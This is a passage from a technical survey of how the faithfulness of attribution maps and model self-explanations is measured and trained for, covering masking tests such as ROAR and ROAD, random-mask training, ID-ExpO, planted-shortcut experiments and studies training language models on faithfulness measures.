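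The paper lists eleven studies that compare such scores between models, including the ones that introduced DiET and REGEX (*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*). Adjusting the scores for each model's best and worst possible results hardly changed the ranking of explainers within a model, but it often changed the ranking of models. For sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between the original and adjusted scores was 0.97 for explainers and 0.47 for models. The adjustment would correct for a model that relies on fewer features, but it would not detect the wrapper, because the wrapper's output does change when the highlighted words are removed.

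Another approach avoids rewarding the classifier for its responses to masked inputs. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) trains one text network to produce both a prediction and a map. The prediction part learns only from whole texts. The map part learns to keep words that are enough for the prediction and leave out words that aren't needed, guided by the network's own output on softly masked texts. The gradient from those outputs changes the map (the map route) but does not directly train the network to respond differently to masked text (the response route).

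Brinner and Zarrieß designed their method partly to prevent a problem that can occur when one network selects words and another predicts the class from those words alone. The selector can classify the text itself and encode the class in its selection, for example by selecting a comma for "positive" and a full stop for "negative". The second network then learns this code, so the selected words don't explain the classification.

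ID-ExpO might have a similar weakness, because its training masks come from the map for the correct class. If the maps for horses and cars tend to have different shapes, the classifier could learn to recognise the class from the outline of the visible region. Researchers could test this by applying the mask from a horse picture to an unrelated picture and checking whether the classifier still classifies it as a horse.

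On movie reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß's network had a comprehensiveness of 0.851 and a sufficiency of −0.029. Shapley value sampling, the best existing explainer on a normal classifier, scored 0.827 and −0.029. The network's F1 score was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for the normal classifier. On a smaller and harder set of scientific abstracts, the network again had higher comprehensiveness than Shapley value sampling (0.697 against 0.587), but its sufficiency was worse (0.088 against −0.012).

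A network can reach high scores even if training doesn't directly reward it for changing how it responds to masked text. Training the map may still change those responses, because the map and the prediction share weights. As with saliency guided training, there is only one random baseline per dataset, so it is unclear how much of the high comprehensiveness comes from the map and how much from the network being unusually sensitive to missing words.

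## Masked inputs as a flaw in the test and as training data

Deletion and insertion tests run a classifier on masked inputs, which are rare in normal training. If its confidence falls when the top-ranked pixels are removed, those pixels may have held evidence it was using, or the masked image may be too unlike its training images for it to handle. The deletion score improves in both cases. Unfamiliar inputs worsen the insertion score, because a classifier that fails on every partly visible image scores badly regardless of the attribution map.

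### Lost evidence or a strange input

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

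In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of a flatworm photograph with black squares. ResNet-50 then predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were covered. The researchers also blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. They compared the network's own LIME maps with maps from a copy trained with a different random seed, maps from a vision transformer, and random rankings. Blacking out the top patches changed the predictions at about the same rate in all four cases, so on this network the test could not distinguish LIME from random rankings.

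Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, averaged deletion scores over 15 combinations of network and dataset, and a random map scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). The difference is tiny compared with the variation between combinations, but a random map should score clearly worse, and it came last in only 2 of the 15.

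### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy on the altered test images indicates better maps. The network was trained on such images, so their unfamiliarity should no longer explain its errors.

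The researchers checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the 12 useless features first, the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the order had been good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. In ROAR's tests on photographs, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did clearly better.

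ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every explainer and removal level. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. For the horse classifier that relies on the source tag, a correct map ranks the tag first. ROAR removes the tag, and the new network learns to recognise the animal instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features. They test several removal levels because they expect accuracy to fall sharply once the last redundant feature is removed.

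The new network could also learn that a grey square in the lower left corner means "horse". In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. For some explainers it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. A ROAR score can therefore depend heavily on how well the shape of the missing region predicts the class.

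ROAR also favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) blurred finished maps without using the image or the classifier, so the blurring could not add any information about the classifier. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because a blurred map removes solid regions, while a sharp one removes scattered pixels that a network can partly reconstruct from their neighbours. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when the images were missing a random half of their pixels and 28.2% accurate when they were missing a random rectangle of the same area.

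Ismail and colleagues compared ROAR with a case where a suitable replacement seems obvious. MNIST digits have a black background, so black pixels are familiar to the classifier and usually carry little information. For a normally trained classifier, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with black, replaced them with the average pixel value, and ran ROAR with the average value. They treated the results from black pixels as the ground truth, and neither of the other two tests gave similar results. They concluded that such tests may be unreliable unless the tester knows what an uninformative pixel looks like.

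Black is not perfectly neutral on MNIST either. Erasing the left side of an 8 can leave a 3, so black pixels can be evidence for another digit. A digit with holes in its strokes is also unusual, even if its individual pixel values are common. The comparison shows that the three procedures disagree, but it is weaker evidence about which one is right.

### Less conspicuous replacement

Another remedy makes the masking harder to notice without retraining the network. Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the neighbours are missing too, solving a set of equations gives all the values at once. They add a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their smoothness. They call the test ROAD (Remove and Debias).

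They compared how eight explainers rank when the most important pixels are removed first and when the least important are removed first. Without retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.58 with the new filling. The new filling also made retraining matter much less, as the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. Testing one explainer took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

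Two tests can agree and both be wrong, because they may share a bias. Blurring the attribution maps improved ROAD results in 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues, slightly more often than it improved ROAR results. Filling in removed pixels with an average of their neighbours can also restore some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove.

Nieradzik and colleagues go further by barely changing the image. They raise or lower every colour value by 1 on its scale of 0 to 255, choosing the direction that most lowers the probability of the correct class. They then undo the changes in the order given by the map. With a good map, the probability recovers early. The probability rose or stayed level at 96.7% of the steps, compared with 65.4% for insertion into a blurred image. The random map came last in all 15 combinations.

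This test has its own bias, towards input-gradient maps. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to one colour value, such a small change to that value raises the loss by about |g|, and undoing the change lowers it by the same amount. The best order is therefore close to the order of the absolute gradients, which is what an input-gradient map shows. SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored highest at 0.562, followed by input gradients at 0.544, while Grad-CAM scored 0.477. On ordinary insertion into a black image, input gradients scored only 0.371 and Grad-CAM 0.694. A horse is still plainly visible after all its pixels have changed by one level, so the test measures sensitivity to tiny changes and is weak evidence of which parts the network needs.

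### Training on random masks

The remaining remedy is to include masked inputs in training so that they are no longer out of distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave the most careful argument for it in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They first reject the usual complaint that the cause of a drop in confidence is ambiguous. For any one trained model, they say, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. A model trained on masked inputs might respond differently, but it would be a different model.

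Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned about the features from its data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the model's output also depends on the random starting weights and on other choices that nobody meant the explanation to describe.

Suppose a language model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and it gives "superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in this training. If the model happens to give the mask token 0.5, the word's importance is 0.4. With another random seed, it might give the token 0.8, and the importance would be 0.1, although both models learned the same thing about "superb". Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

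The researchers' solution adds a copy of every text in each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on randomly masked texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and it no longer mattered much how they removed the words.

Explanation scores often got worse after training on random masks. One search method tries many random selections of words, usually within a budget of 1,000 model runs, and keeps the best. Its comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Its sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 to 15.4 on SNLI, which has the same task as e-SNLI, but changed little on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get on a normal model because its confidence on strange inputs is easily pushed towards 0 or 1. They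 warn that seeming "more easily explained" is not a good reason to prefer the normal model.

Jain and colleagues tried the same remedy on images by blacking out a random half of the patches during training. The four kinds of ranking that had been indistinguishable on ResNet-50 could then be told apart, and the network's own LIME maps did best. Vision transformers hardly needed the extra training, because they process an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. ID-ExpO cannot easily leave patches out, because Yoshikawa and Iwata's image network is convolutional and needs a value for every pixel, and because a soft mask needs patches that are partly present.

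Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the idea to every degree of masking in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each batch and left the other half unmasked. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on any of 16 datasets, although it needed roughly twice as many passes through the data and some runs on synthetic reasoning tasks failed to converge.

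They also checked whether the masks chosen by explainers were familiar to the model, since it had trained only on random ones. They used a statistical test to compare the model's internal activity on texts masked by explainers with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. The test found a consistent difference after ordinary fine-tuning but not after the new training, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar.

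Madsen and colleagues then scored each explainer by how much faster its ranking lowered the model's performance than random masking did. On SST-2, masking each word alone and recording the fall in the output scored 51.6%, plain gradients scored 12.2%, and gradients multiplied by the input scored −3.7%, which is worse than random masking. They believe their training also makes explanations more faithful, but they did not test this against ordinary fine-tuning because they consider the measure invalid on a model that wasn't fine-tuned on masked inputs.

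### ID-ExpO's claim to handle the problem

Yoshikawa and Iwata cite the results of Jain and colleagues and argue that ID-ExpO deals with the problem "naturally", because its losses also train the classifier on masked images. This is true of the insertion loss, which rewards the correct answer on a masked image just as random-mask training does. The deletion loss, however, rewards the classifier for no longer giving the correct answer. Both losses make masked images familiar to the classifier, but the deletion loss also trains it to respond to them as the test rewards, which the wrapper of Hsia and colleagues did by design. The objection of Hase and colleagues would still apply, since part of the score may reflect what the classifier learned about masks, when people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned about horses.

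Yoshikawa and Iwata also argue that any remaining bias works against ID-ExpO. A classifier that is sensitive to masking changes its prediction even when unimportant pixels are masked, which can unfairly improve its scores. They conclude that ID-ExpO's lead over such classifiers must come from more faithful explanations.

The argument is reasonable for deletion. It fits the results of Hase and colleagues, who found that comprehensiveness scores under random search fell on every dataset once the model had been trained on randomly masked inputs.

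For insertion, the bias is in the opposite direction. Hooker and colleagues' networks were 0.5% accurate on images with a random tenth of the pixels visible, but 63.53% accurate if they had trained on such images. This accuracy is much like an early point in an insertion test with a random ranking, and it rose by 63 points without using any attribution maps. Hooker and colleagues trained from scratch at that exact level of masking, so ID-ExpO's gentler fine-tuning probably has a much smaller effect. But the plain fine-tuning it is compared with includes no masked images, so ID-ExpO would have an advantage on insertion even if its maps were no better.

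Suppose a classifier's insertion score is 0.45 with its own attribution maps and 0.30 with random orders, and fine-tuning raises these to 0.70 and 0.60. The score with its own maps has improved by 0.25, but its margin over the random-order score has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.10.

The stability version of ExpO, which trains on randomly masked inputs, provides a rough check on the effect of familiarity with masks. In the Grad-CAM comparison on CIFAR-10, its advantage over plain fine-tuning was about a third of ID-ExpO's, measured by the number of images on which both the deletion and insertion scores improved. Familiarity with random masks could therefore account for about a third of ID-ExpO's advantage.

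That estimate could easily be too low. If each of the 64 patches has a 50% chance of being masked, nearly all the random masks keep between 20 and 44 patches, so this version of ExpO hardly ever trains on the nearly empty images at the start of the insertion test. Its loss also works against a good deletion score. An image counts only if both scores improve, so the estimate could miss a large gain in insertion.

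### Separating familiarity from better maps

The most direct control would repeat ID-ExpO's fine-tuning with random masks instead of the explainer's and keep the same losses, weights, replacement value and number of visible pixels. If insertion scores rose almost as much, the explainer's ranking would have contributed little to the gain. A second version without the deletion loss would show the effect of ordinary random-mask training.

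Substitute masks should match the originals in shape as well as size. The bird photographs show how much more a solid rectangle removes than scattered pixels of the same total area, and Grad-CAM and LIME both mask whole patches, often next to one another. A good substitute would be the attribution map of another training image, which has a realistic shape but no connection to the picture it masks. Comparing maps from the same class with maps from a different class would also show how much the classifier learns from the mask's outline alone, which is the leak that Rong and colleagues found.

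For the same reason, any random rankings scored on the fine-tuned classifier should have the same patch size as the real maps. The useful figure is how much better the real maps score than the random rankings, before and after fine-tuning.

Finally, the tester could use a replacement value that never appeared in training. With ID-ExpO, the classifier is trained on the same value thousands of times and may learn to treat it as a sign that something is missing. If the gains disappeared when the test used black or a blur instead of the average colour, they would depend on that learned sign. But a new value also makes the masked images unfamiliar again, so scores would probably fall somewhat even for a classifier with excellent maps. Comparing the real maps with random rankings under the new value would help to separate the two effects.

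The table shows which of these checks appear in the studies that trained models on masked inputs.

| Study | Training on random masks | Random rankings on the same model | Replacement value not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshikawa and Iwata | Partly, in the stability version of ExpO | None reported | None reported |
| Hase and colleagues | Yes | Partly, as accuracy after random removal | None reported |
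| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only on normally trained models |
| Madsen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None reported |

Hase, Jain, Madsen and their colleagues used random masks as a remedy and never trained on masks chosen by an explainer, so their results can't show what the explainer's ranking adds. The nearest published control for a loss like ID-ExpO's is the version of UNIREX with random word scores, but that experiment used text, where the highlighted words need not be adjacent. For images, the check on random rankings would be the easiest to add because it only requires running classifiers that Yoshikawa and Iwata have already trained.

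## Results on measures that were not trained on

If ID-ExpO makes attribution maps more faithful, the maps should also do better on faithfulness tests that are not in its loss. If the classifier has only learned to react to masked pictures in ways that improve the insertion and deletion scores, other scores should stay the same or get worse. A new test is more informative the less it shares with the loss. A test that masks pictures in the map's order and fills the gaps with the same colour nearly repeats the training objective, while a test with a known answer has much less in common with it.

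Two losses from the same family have been evaluated with tests that differ more from the losses themselves. ExpO's explanations helped people steer a model's predicted house price, while saliency guided training had mixed results on time series whose informative parts were known. The channel test, which switches off parts of the network, also differs greatly from these losses. Zhang and McMillan point out that insertion and deletion scores depend only on the network's outputs for a sequence of masked inputs and place no constraint on its internal computation. The same is true of every test that only masks inputs, so scores on several such tests could improve together without the maps becoming more faithful.

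### ID-ExpO on sensitivity-n

Yoshikawa and Iwata tested their image classifiers on sensitivity-n, a measure of faithfulness that ID-ExpO does not optimise. The tester removes n features at random, adds up their scores in the attribution map, and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. After many random removals, the tester computes the correlation between the summed scores and the falls in confidence. A correlation of 1 means that the map's scores track the effect of removal perfectly.

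The earlier classifier has four features, which add 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the probability. There are six ways to remove two of them, and the table compares three maps on those six pairs.

| Map's scores for a, b, c, d | Deletion score | Sensitivity-n, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.275 | 1.00 |
| 40, 3, 2, 1 | 0.275 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.525 | −0.91 |

The first two maps tie on the deletion test, which uses only the order of their scores. Sensitivity-n also uses the sizes of the scores, so it adds some information that the insertion and deletion losses lack.

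The original sensitivity-n measure removes single features, which for an image means pixels. LIME and Grad-CAM give the same score to a whole patch, so Yoshikawa and Iwata masked four random patches instead. ID-ExpO consistently improved this version of sensitivity-n on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and neither version of ExpO did. Yoshikawa and Iwata conclude that ID-ExpO does not overfit the insertion and deletion metrics.

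The improvement in sensitivity-n is good evidence that ID-ExpO did not mainly teach the classifier to lose confidence at any sign of masking. A classifier that did this might give "horse" a probability of 0.9 on the whole picture and 0.1 as soon as anything is missing. Every map, even a random one, would then get an excellent deletion score of 0.1. But sensitivity-n should not improve, because the confidence would fall by 0.8 whichever patches were missing, and no map can correlate with a constant fall.

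Familiarity with masked pictures is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both versions of ExpO trained the classifier on masked pictures too. It is a little surprising that the fidelity version did not improve, since it trains the classifier to respond to masks as LIME's linear formula predicts, and sensitivity-n tests something very similar. One possible reason is that the fidelity loss measures squared error. Halving the classifier's response to every mask would cut that error to a quarter without changing the correlation that sensitivity-n measures.

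Sensitivity-n is only partly independent of the losses, because it also scores a map by the classifier's response to masked pictures. The earlier classifier, which uses nine patches on whole pictures but loses confidence only when the three highlighted ones are missing, could also do well on this test. Its map would get a perfect score if removing each of the three lowered confidence by the same amount. The insertion and deletion losses reward this behaviour, so a high sensitivity-n score cannot rule it out.

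The test also covers a narrow range of inputs. When a picture has 64 patches, masking four leaves about 94% of it visible. If the evidence for the class lies in six of the patches, about two thirds of the random masks miss all six, and the score then depends heavily on small changes in confidence. An advantage of testing the classifier on nearly whole pictures is that they resemble the pictures it will be used on.

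The published comparison uses the 30% setting, in which ID-ExpO lost accuracy on photographs. It doesn't show whether sensitivity-n also improves at the 50% setting, where accuracy held up better.

### Adversarially robust networks

Earlier work had found that adversarially robust networks have more faithful input gradients than normally trained ones. To see whether this advantage extends to LIME and Grad-CAM, Yoshikawa and Iwata also compared ID-ExpO with a publicly available robust ResNet-50. It was no more accurate on CIFAR-10 (0.854) than their own ResNet-18 after ID-ExpO. The robust network scored 0.282 on insertion and 0.433 on deletion with Grad-CAM, and 0.456 on insertion and 0.222 on deletion with LIME. ID-ExpO did much better on insertion and about as well or better on deletion.

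This comparison is less informative than the one on sensitivity-n because it uses the two scores that ID-ExpO trains for and adversarial training does not. The networks also differ in size and in their entire training history. The robust network may be less confident in general, which would produce a large gap on insertion and a small one on deletion regardless of the quality of the maps. It would be fairer to train copies of the same ResNet-18 with each method and score them on a measure that neither method optimises.

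Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, came closer to this design but did not use ID-ExpO. They trained the same type of network in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an added block that blurs the network's feature maps. None of the three losses includes a term for explanations, so training did not optimise any of the saliency-map scores.

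A calculation for a one-layer network motivates the blurring. When the input changes slightly, the network's gradient map changes by at most the greatest curvature of the network's output function, times the squared length of its weight vector, times the size of the input change. Blurring should reduce sharp changes inside the network and so keep the map steadier.

They measured faithfulness with ROAD, the test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, and averaged the scores over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. A higher score is better here.

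| | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ROAD, input gradients | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ROAD, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ROAD, input gradients | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAD, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
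| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, ROAD, input gradients | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, ROAD, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Robust training improved ROAD scores on CIFAR-10 and, for integrated gradients, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it made no real difference, and adding the blurring lowered the score for integrated gradients. The gains were modest and came with a drop of 10 to 30 points in accuracy, far more than ID-ExpO appears to lose at its 50% setting.

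Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when the researchers added noise to the image. But it made them less stable relative to the network's output, so a map could change noticeably when the raw class scores hardly changed. On Fashion-MNIST, instability relative to the output rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for input gradients, and the blurring reduced it only to 11.77.

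Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate input-gradient maps from 1 to 5. When asked whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, the students gave average ratings of 2.08 for the normal network, 2.99 for the adversarial one and 3.33 for the one with blurring. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. These ratings measure how plausible the maps seemed, since the students could not check what the networks had used. They trusted the blurred network most, although it was about ten points less accurate than the normal one on both datasets. ExpO's user study is better evidence of usefulness because its participants had to act on the explanations, and the model's response showed whether they were right.

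### A consistency loss on brain scans

The loss that Akter and colleagues applied to brain scans trains the classifier so that cropping or flipping a slice changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way, which is a different property from faithfulness. The loss is low when the original map, after the same crop or flip, is more similar to the new slice's map than to the maps of other slices in the batch. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but training did not use the outlines.

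The table gives the average and standard deviation over five groups of patients. "Saliency inside the tumour" is the share of the map's total score that falls within the outline. For region removal, the researchers divided each slice into 70 regions and removed them in order of average score.

| | Normal training | With the consistency loss | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pixel falls on the tumour | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 | Higher |
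| Saliency inside the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 | Higher |

The maps pointed to the tumour more often, but the three tests of faithfulness gave three different results. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. Results for single tumour types were just as mixed. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 while insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92 while region removal worsened from 0.42 to 0.39.

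The results for pituitary tumours show why better pointing is poor evidence of faithfulness. Both networks recognised these tumours with more than 94% accuracy, yet the map's highest pixel fell on the tumour in only 7% of slices after normal training and 13% with the new loss. The maps may have been wrong, or the network may have relied on something outside the tumour, which earlier work showed to be possible in this dataset. If the network did rely on something else, a faithful map should point away from the tumour, and training it to point at the tumour would make it less faithful.

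Akter and colleagues argue that researchers should separately measure the property a loss trains for, agreement with annotated regions, and faithfulness. Their own loss trains for consistency, but they show only a few maps of flipped slices and report no numerical measure of it. If consistency did not improve, it would be hard to say what the loss had changed.

### Planted shortcuts

A dataset with planted evidence allows a stricter check, because researchers can directly test what the classifier uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted Fashion-MNIST clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to name the clothing. They planted one of three shortcuts in the pictures: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the clothing class, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut agreed with the correct class in 50%, 80% or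 95% of the training pictures.

All four losses in the comparison use the outline of the clothing as the region a person would want the network to rely on. ID-ExpO instead takes its regions from the explainer.

| Loss (the paper's name) | What it trains the network to do |
|---|---|
| Object only (Sufficiency) | Name the item when everything around it is a plain average colour |
| Object removed (Uncertainty) | Give every class the same probability when a circle covers the item |
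| No attribution outside (Invariance) | Keep the input-gradient map's scores inside the outline |
| Matching map (Alignment) | Make the input-gradient map resemble the outline |

The object-only loss is very close to ID-ExpO's insertion loss with a hard mask drawn by a person. The object-removed loss resembles the deletion loss, but it also specifies what the network should predict once the object is removed. Both change only how the network responds to masked pictures, while the other two losses act directly on the map.

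Dembinsky and colleagues tested accuracy on pictures whose shortcuts no longer matched the class. The object-only loss raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, while the losses on the map raised it by at most 1.6. The researchers also showed the networks the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. The object-only loss shifted the networks most clearly towards the clothing, mainly for the coloured square and backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing, so masking the background cannot remove it. The object-removed loss was the least reliable and rarely improved accuracy.

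The order was reversed for the maps. The two losses that act on them raised the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, while the object-only loss raised it less. A network could therefore learn to produce maps that highlight the clothing while still relying heavily on the shortcut.

These gains also depended on the explainer. The losses used input gradients during training, and the improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which query the network on masked pictures. This suggests a simple check for ID-ExpO. One could fine-tune a classifier through Grad-CAM and test its LIME maps, then fine-tune another through LIME and test its Grad-CAM maps. If the classifier itself had become simpler to describe, both explainers should do better.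 Yoshikawa and Iwata do not report such a test.

The faithfulness results are harder to interpret. Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in the map's order and also in the reverse order, and recorded at each step whether the network still predicted the same class. With n steps, their score is

sum over steps i of (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Lᵢ is 1 if the prediction stays the same when the least important pixels are removed first, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is defined the same way, but with the most important pixels removed first. A good map gets a high score. With 20 steps, the first step counts about six times as much as the tenth.

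This score often fell when the network's behaviour improved. When the backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, the object-only loss improved accuracy and made ResNet-18 rely more on the clothing, but the score fell for all six explainers. When the coloured square matched the class 95% of the time, combining all four losses improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the clothing and made the maps agree better with the outline, but the score again fell across the explainers.

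Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network, which remained sensitive to the square. They also note that the original maps could be highly faithful, because they correctly showed that the network relied on the square. The size of the evidence may matter too. Removing a small square can change the prediction at the first step, which affects the score most, while a network that recognises a whole coat may keep its prediction until much of the coat is gone. The best score any map could reach would then be lower for the better network.

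So a rise or fall in the score does not prove that the maps became more or less faithful. The tests with only the clothing or only the shortcut avoid this problem, because they measure what the network relies on without using a map. But they use masked pictures, and the object-only loss trains on pictures that show only the clothing. Accuracy on whole pictures with random shortcuts is therefore the most independent evidence that the loss changed what the network uses.

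The accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each loss using accuracy on the same test pictures. They also tuned the four losses separately before combining them, so tuning them together might improve the combined results. Real shortcuts are also rarely as easy to separate from the object as a square in the corner.

### Sufficiency and words that people marked

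Researchers have run similar experiments on text, where people mark the words that justify a label. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models on 14 classification tasks with a loss that pushes the last layer's attention weights towards the marked words. They asked whether sufficiency, the fall in confidence when the model sees only the marked words, predicts where this training helps.

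The training raised the average F1 score on only 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. The clearest success was BERT at recognising arguments, where its F1 score rose by 14% on test texts about new topics but by only 1% on test texts about the same topics as the training texts.

Sufficiency did not predict these gains. If the marked words are nearly enough to get the right answer, they should be a strong cue, and training on them should help more. For BERT, the correlation was in the expected direction, at −0.49, but with only six datasets it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). For the other models, it was weak or absent.

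Among individual texts, the model was sometimes more likely to classify those with worse sufficiency scores correctly, contrary to what the researchers expected. A worse score means that the model lost more confidence without the surrounding words. On the task where training had helped BERT most, the trained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the worst-scoring tenth of the texts than on the best-scoring tenth. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the surrounding words more than the value of the marked ones.

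Part of this pattern follows from the formula. Sufficiency here is the probability of the correct label given the full text minus its probability given only the marked words, and lower scores count as better. Suppose the marked words alone give the correct label a probability of 0.6. If the full text gives it 0.9, the prediction is right and sufficiency is 0.3. If the full text gives it 0.2, the prediction is wrong and sufficiency is −0.4. Correct predictions therefore tend to score worse even if the marked words are equally informative.

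The same arithmetic affects comparisons between classifiers, because training that lowers a model's confidence on whole texts improves its sufficiency even if the model handles the selected words no differently. People rather than an explainer selected the words in this study, so the results do not measure the faithfulness of attribution maps. But they do give reason to doubt sufficiency as an independent check on training with some other loss.

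### Language models trained on faithfulness measures

Some recent studies train large language models on one measure of faithfulness and then test them on others, an experiment mostly missing from research on attribution maps. However, these studies use a different kind of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes highlighted words, the text version of an attribution map, from free-text explanations and from chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

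Training can change an attribution map only by changing the classifier. But a language model writes its own explanation, so training could make the explanation more accurate without changing the decision. Success with written explanations therefore doesn't show that training can make a classifier easier to explain.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the one word that mattered most for their own prediction. For each training text, they masked every word in turn and used the one whose removal lowered the prediction's probability most as the correct answer. They trained other models to black out that word or to replace it so that the prediction would change. In each case, an explanation counts as faithful if the edit changes the prediction.

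Training raised this score in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style of explanation. On short messages labelled by sentiment, the larger model's share of faithful explanations rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when it named a word, and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it rewrote the text. Training in one style also tended to help in the others, which is encouraging, but all three styles are tested by whether an edit changes the prediction. The gains carried over reliably to new tasks only when the model named a word. In that style, training on sentiment raised the scores on two other tasks by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points.

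Transfer was much weaker when the tests differed more. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted either a random word or a person's opinion into a question. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it had not. After training on random words, Llama3.1-8B reached a correlation of 0.536 between an insertion's influence and its mention, and Qwen3-8B reached 0.404. The same Llama model reached only 0.178 on inserted opinions. Qwen3-8B showed no transfer to opinions, and neither model transferred from opinions to random words.

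Even the gains on the trained measure may be partly an artefact. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered to the model's decisions, and they did not update those labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's decisions might have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the correlation without making the explanations more faithful to the original decisions. The explanations also became shorter, because a shorter explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant.

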